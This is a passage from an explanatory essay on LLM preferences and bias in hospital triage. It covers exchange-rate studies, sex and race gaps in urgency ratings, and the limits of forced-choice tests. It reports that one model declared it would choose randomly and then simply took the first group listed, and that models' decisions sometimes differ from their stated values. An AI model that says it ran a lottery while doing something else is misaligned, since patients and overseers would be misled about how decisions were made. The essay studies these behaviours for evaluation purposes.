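Such a rate would depend on both how strongly the model prefers one role to another and how much the number of people affects its choices. Suppose that b is 0.7 higher for a nurse than for a bookkeeper. If a is 1, one nurse is worth about two bookkeepers. If a is 0.2, one nurse is worth about 33. The model's preference for one nurse over one bookkeeper is the same in both cases, but numbers affect its choices less in the second. A very high exchange rate can therefore come from a mild preference in a model whose choices barely depend on the number of deaths.

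Another problem is that Mazeika and colleagues asked which state of the world a model would prefer, not who should get help. A hospital manager might be more relieved to hear that a nurse had survived than that a bookkeeper had, and still toss a coin to decide which of them to help. The prompt also had no option for treating people equally. Reversing the order of the options prevents a model that always picks the first one from seeming to have a preference, but a model that would rather draw lots still has to choose.

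Despite these objections, the models do have stable tendencies when answering this kind of question, even if the exchange rates exaggerate them. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a contradictory loop of the kind that Pokharel and colleagues counted, far fewer than random answers would produce.

### Status that nobody asked the model to consider

A patient's identity can also affect the output of triage software whose only task is to judge urgency. In *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) took records from an American emergency department and made 12 copies of each, changing only the patient's sex and race. Models then rated the urgency of each copy from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

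Claude 3 Sonnet rated women as more urgent than men with otherwise identical records, giving women an average of 2.68 and men 2.95, where a lower number means more urgent. GPT-4o mini gave white men 3.05 and Native Hawaiian women 2.38, a gap of two-thirds of a level. A hospital that checked only whether its software disadvantaged women would have missed these gaps. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant differences by sex or race. When the researchers told Claude 3 Sonnet to reason step by step, the gap between men and women almost disappeared, but a smaller gap remained in Claude 3 Haiku.

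Lee and colleagues did not vary patients' jobs, but their design would work well for testing whether jobs affect the ratings. A hospital could make versions of its own records that describe the patient as an intensive care nurse, a bookkeeper or unemployed, or that mention no job, and compare the ratings. Some differences might have a medical explanation, such as a nurse's greater exposure to infection, so the test should include conditions like a broken hip, where the job is medically irrelevant.

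A hidden effect of this kind would be harder to correct than an open priority point because the triage team would see only an ordinary medical score. If the software had already rated the nurse as sicker because of her job, and the hospital then subtracted a point under a rule like Pittsburgh's, her job would count twice.

Past decisions given to a model as examples could introduce the same bias. In Lee and colleagues' tests on Korean emergency patients, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 52% to 72% when the prompt included 40 similar past cases with the level each patient had received. Hospitals may well want such a large gain. But if staff had tended to see their own colleagues sooner, the model could learn from the examples to prioritize hospital staff too.

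### From forced choices to deployed systems

The models in these studies become outdated quickly. The table lists some of the models each group tested, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer ones since.

| Study | What differed between the options | Some of the models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Samway and colleagues | Status, age, sex, fitness and number of people | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
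| Dickerson and colleagues | Age, drinking, dependents and other traits | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Nationality, or particular individuals | GPT-4o |
| Lee and colleagues | Sex and race | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, o3-mini |
| Zhao and colleagues | The value that each action served | GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Chandak and colleagues | The value that each action served | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro |
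| Hosseini and colleagues | Past behaviour that harmed health | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Even a test of the newest model would not show directly what it would do as an agent managing a hospital's beds. A forced choice removes most of an agent's other options, such as asking when the nurse will be fit for work, looking up the hospital's policy or calling a doctor. Samway and colleagues asked a question up to ten times if a model refused or answered in the wrong format. Most of the failures seem to have been about format, but a model that refused at first could still have chosen someone on one of the nine later attempts.

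Small changes to a test can also shift the results considerably. Hosseini and colleagues usually asked their questions within one long conversation, and the models chose at random 83% of the time. When they asked each question separately, the figure fell to 64%. They also reworded the third option for five of the models, which took it 79% of the time when it was "decide randomly" but 59% when it was "decline to choose". An agent that had already allocated 30 beds that day would have a long history of its own decisions in its context, and nobody knows how that would affect its next choice.

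Choosing at random is also easier in a test than on a ward. In Hosseini and colleagues' study, the model only had to select the words "decide randomly", whereas an agent would have to carry out the draw. In one of Samway and colleagues' dilemmas, a model concluded that it should choose randomly between two criminals and two women, then took the first group listed. If a hospital's system did that, patients at the top of the list would get the ventilators, and the log might still record a lottery. Giving the agent a random number generator and checking that it uses it would easily prevent this.

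Pokharel and colleagues cite research in which models contradicted themselves more often when the things they compared were of similar quality. The nurse and the bookkeeper are a close case by design, so we may learn less about a model's behaviour from its answer about them than from its answer about a surgeon and a convicted murderer.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models' forced choices predicted their answers to open questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire. The researchers compared each answer with the utilities they had already estimated. The largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but the utilities did not predict a large share of the answers, and the models only had to say what they would do, not act on it. Papers by Hosseini and colleagues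 and by Chandak and colleagues both cite work in which models' decisions differed from their stated values.

Forced choices are therefore useful for finding out which details a model responds to, but they don't reliably show how often a working system would favour the nurse. To estimate that, a hospital would need to run the system in a simulated ward, with its real policy, records and tools, and change one patient's job between runs. It should do this both with and without the policy, since a model might follow a written rule and still favour nurses in cases the rule doesn't cover.

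Detecting a small preference also takes many cases. If the system picks the nurse in 55% of ties instead of 50%, a hospital would need nearly 800 different tied cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is far more than most hospitals would see in an epidemic, but software can work through that many invented cases in an afternoon.
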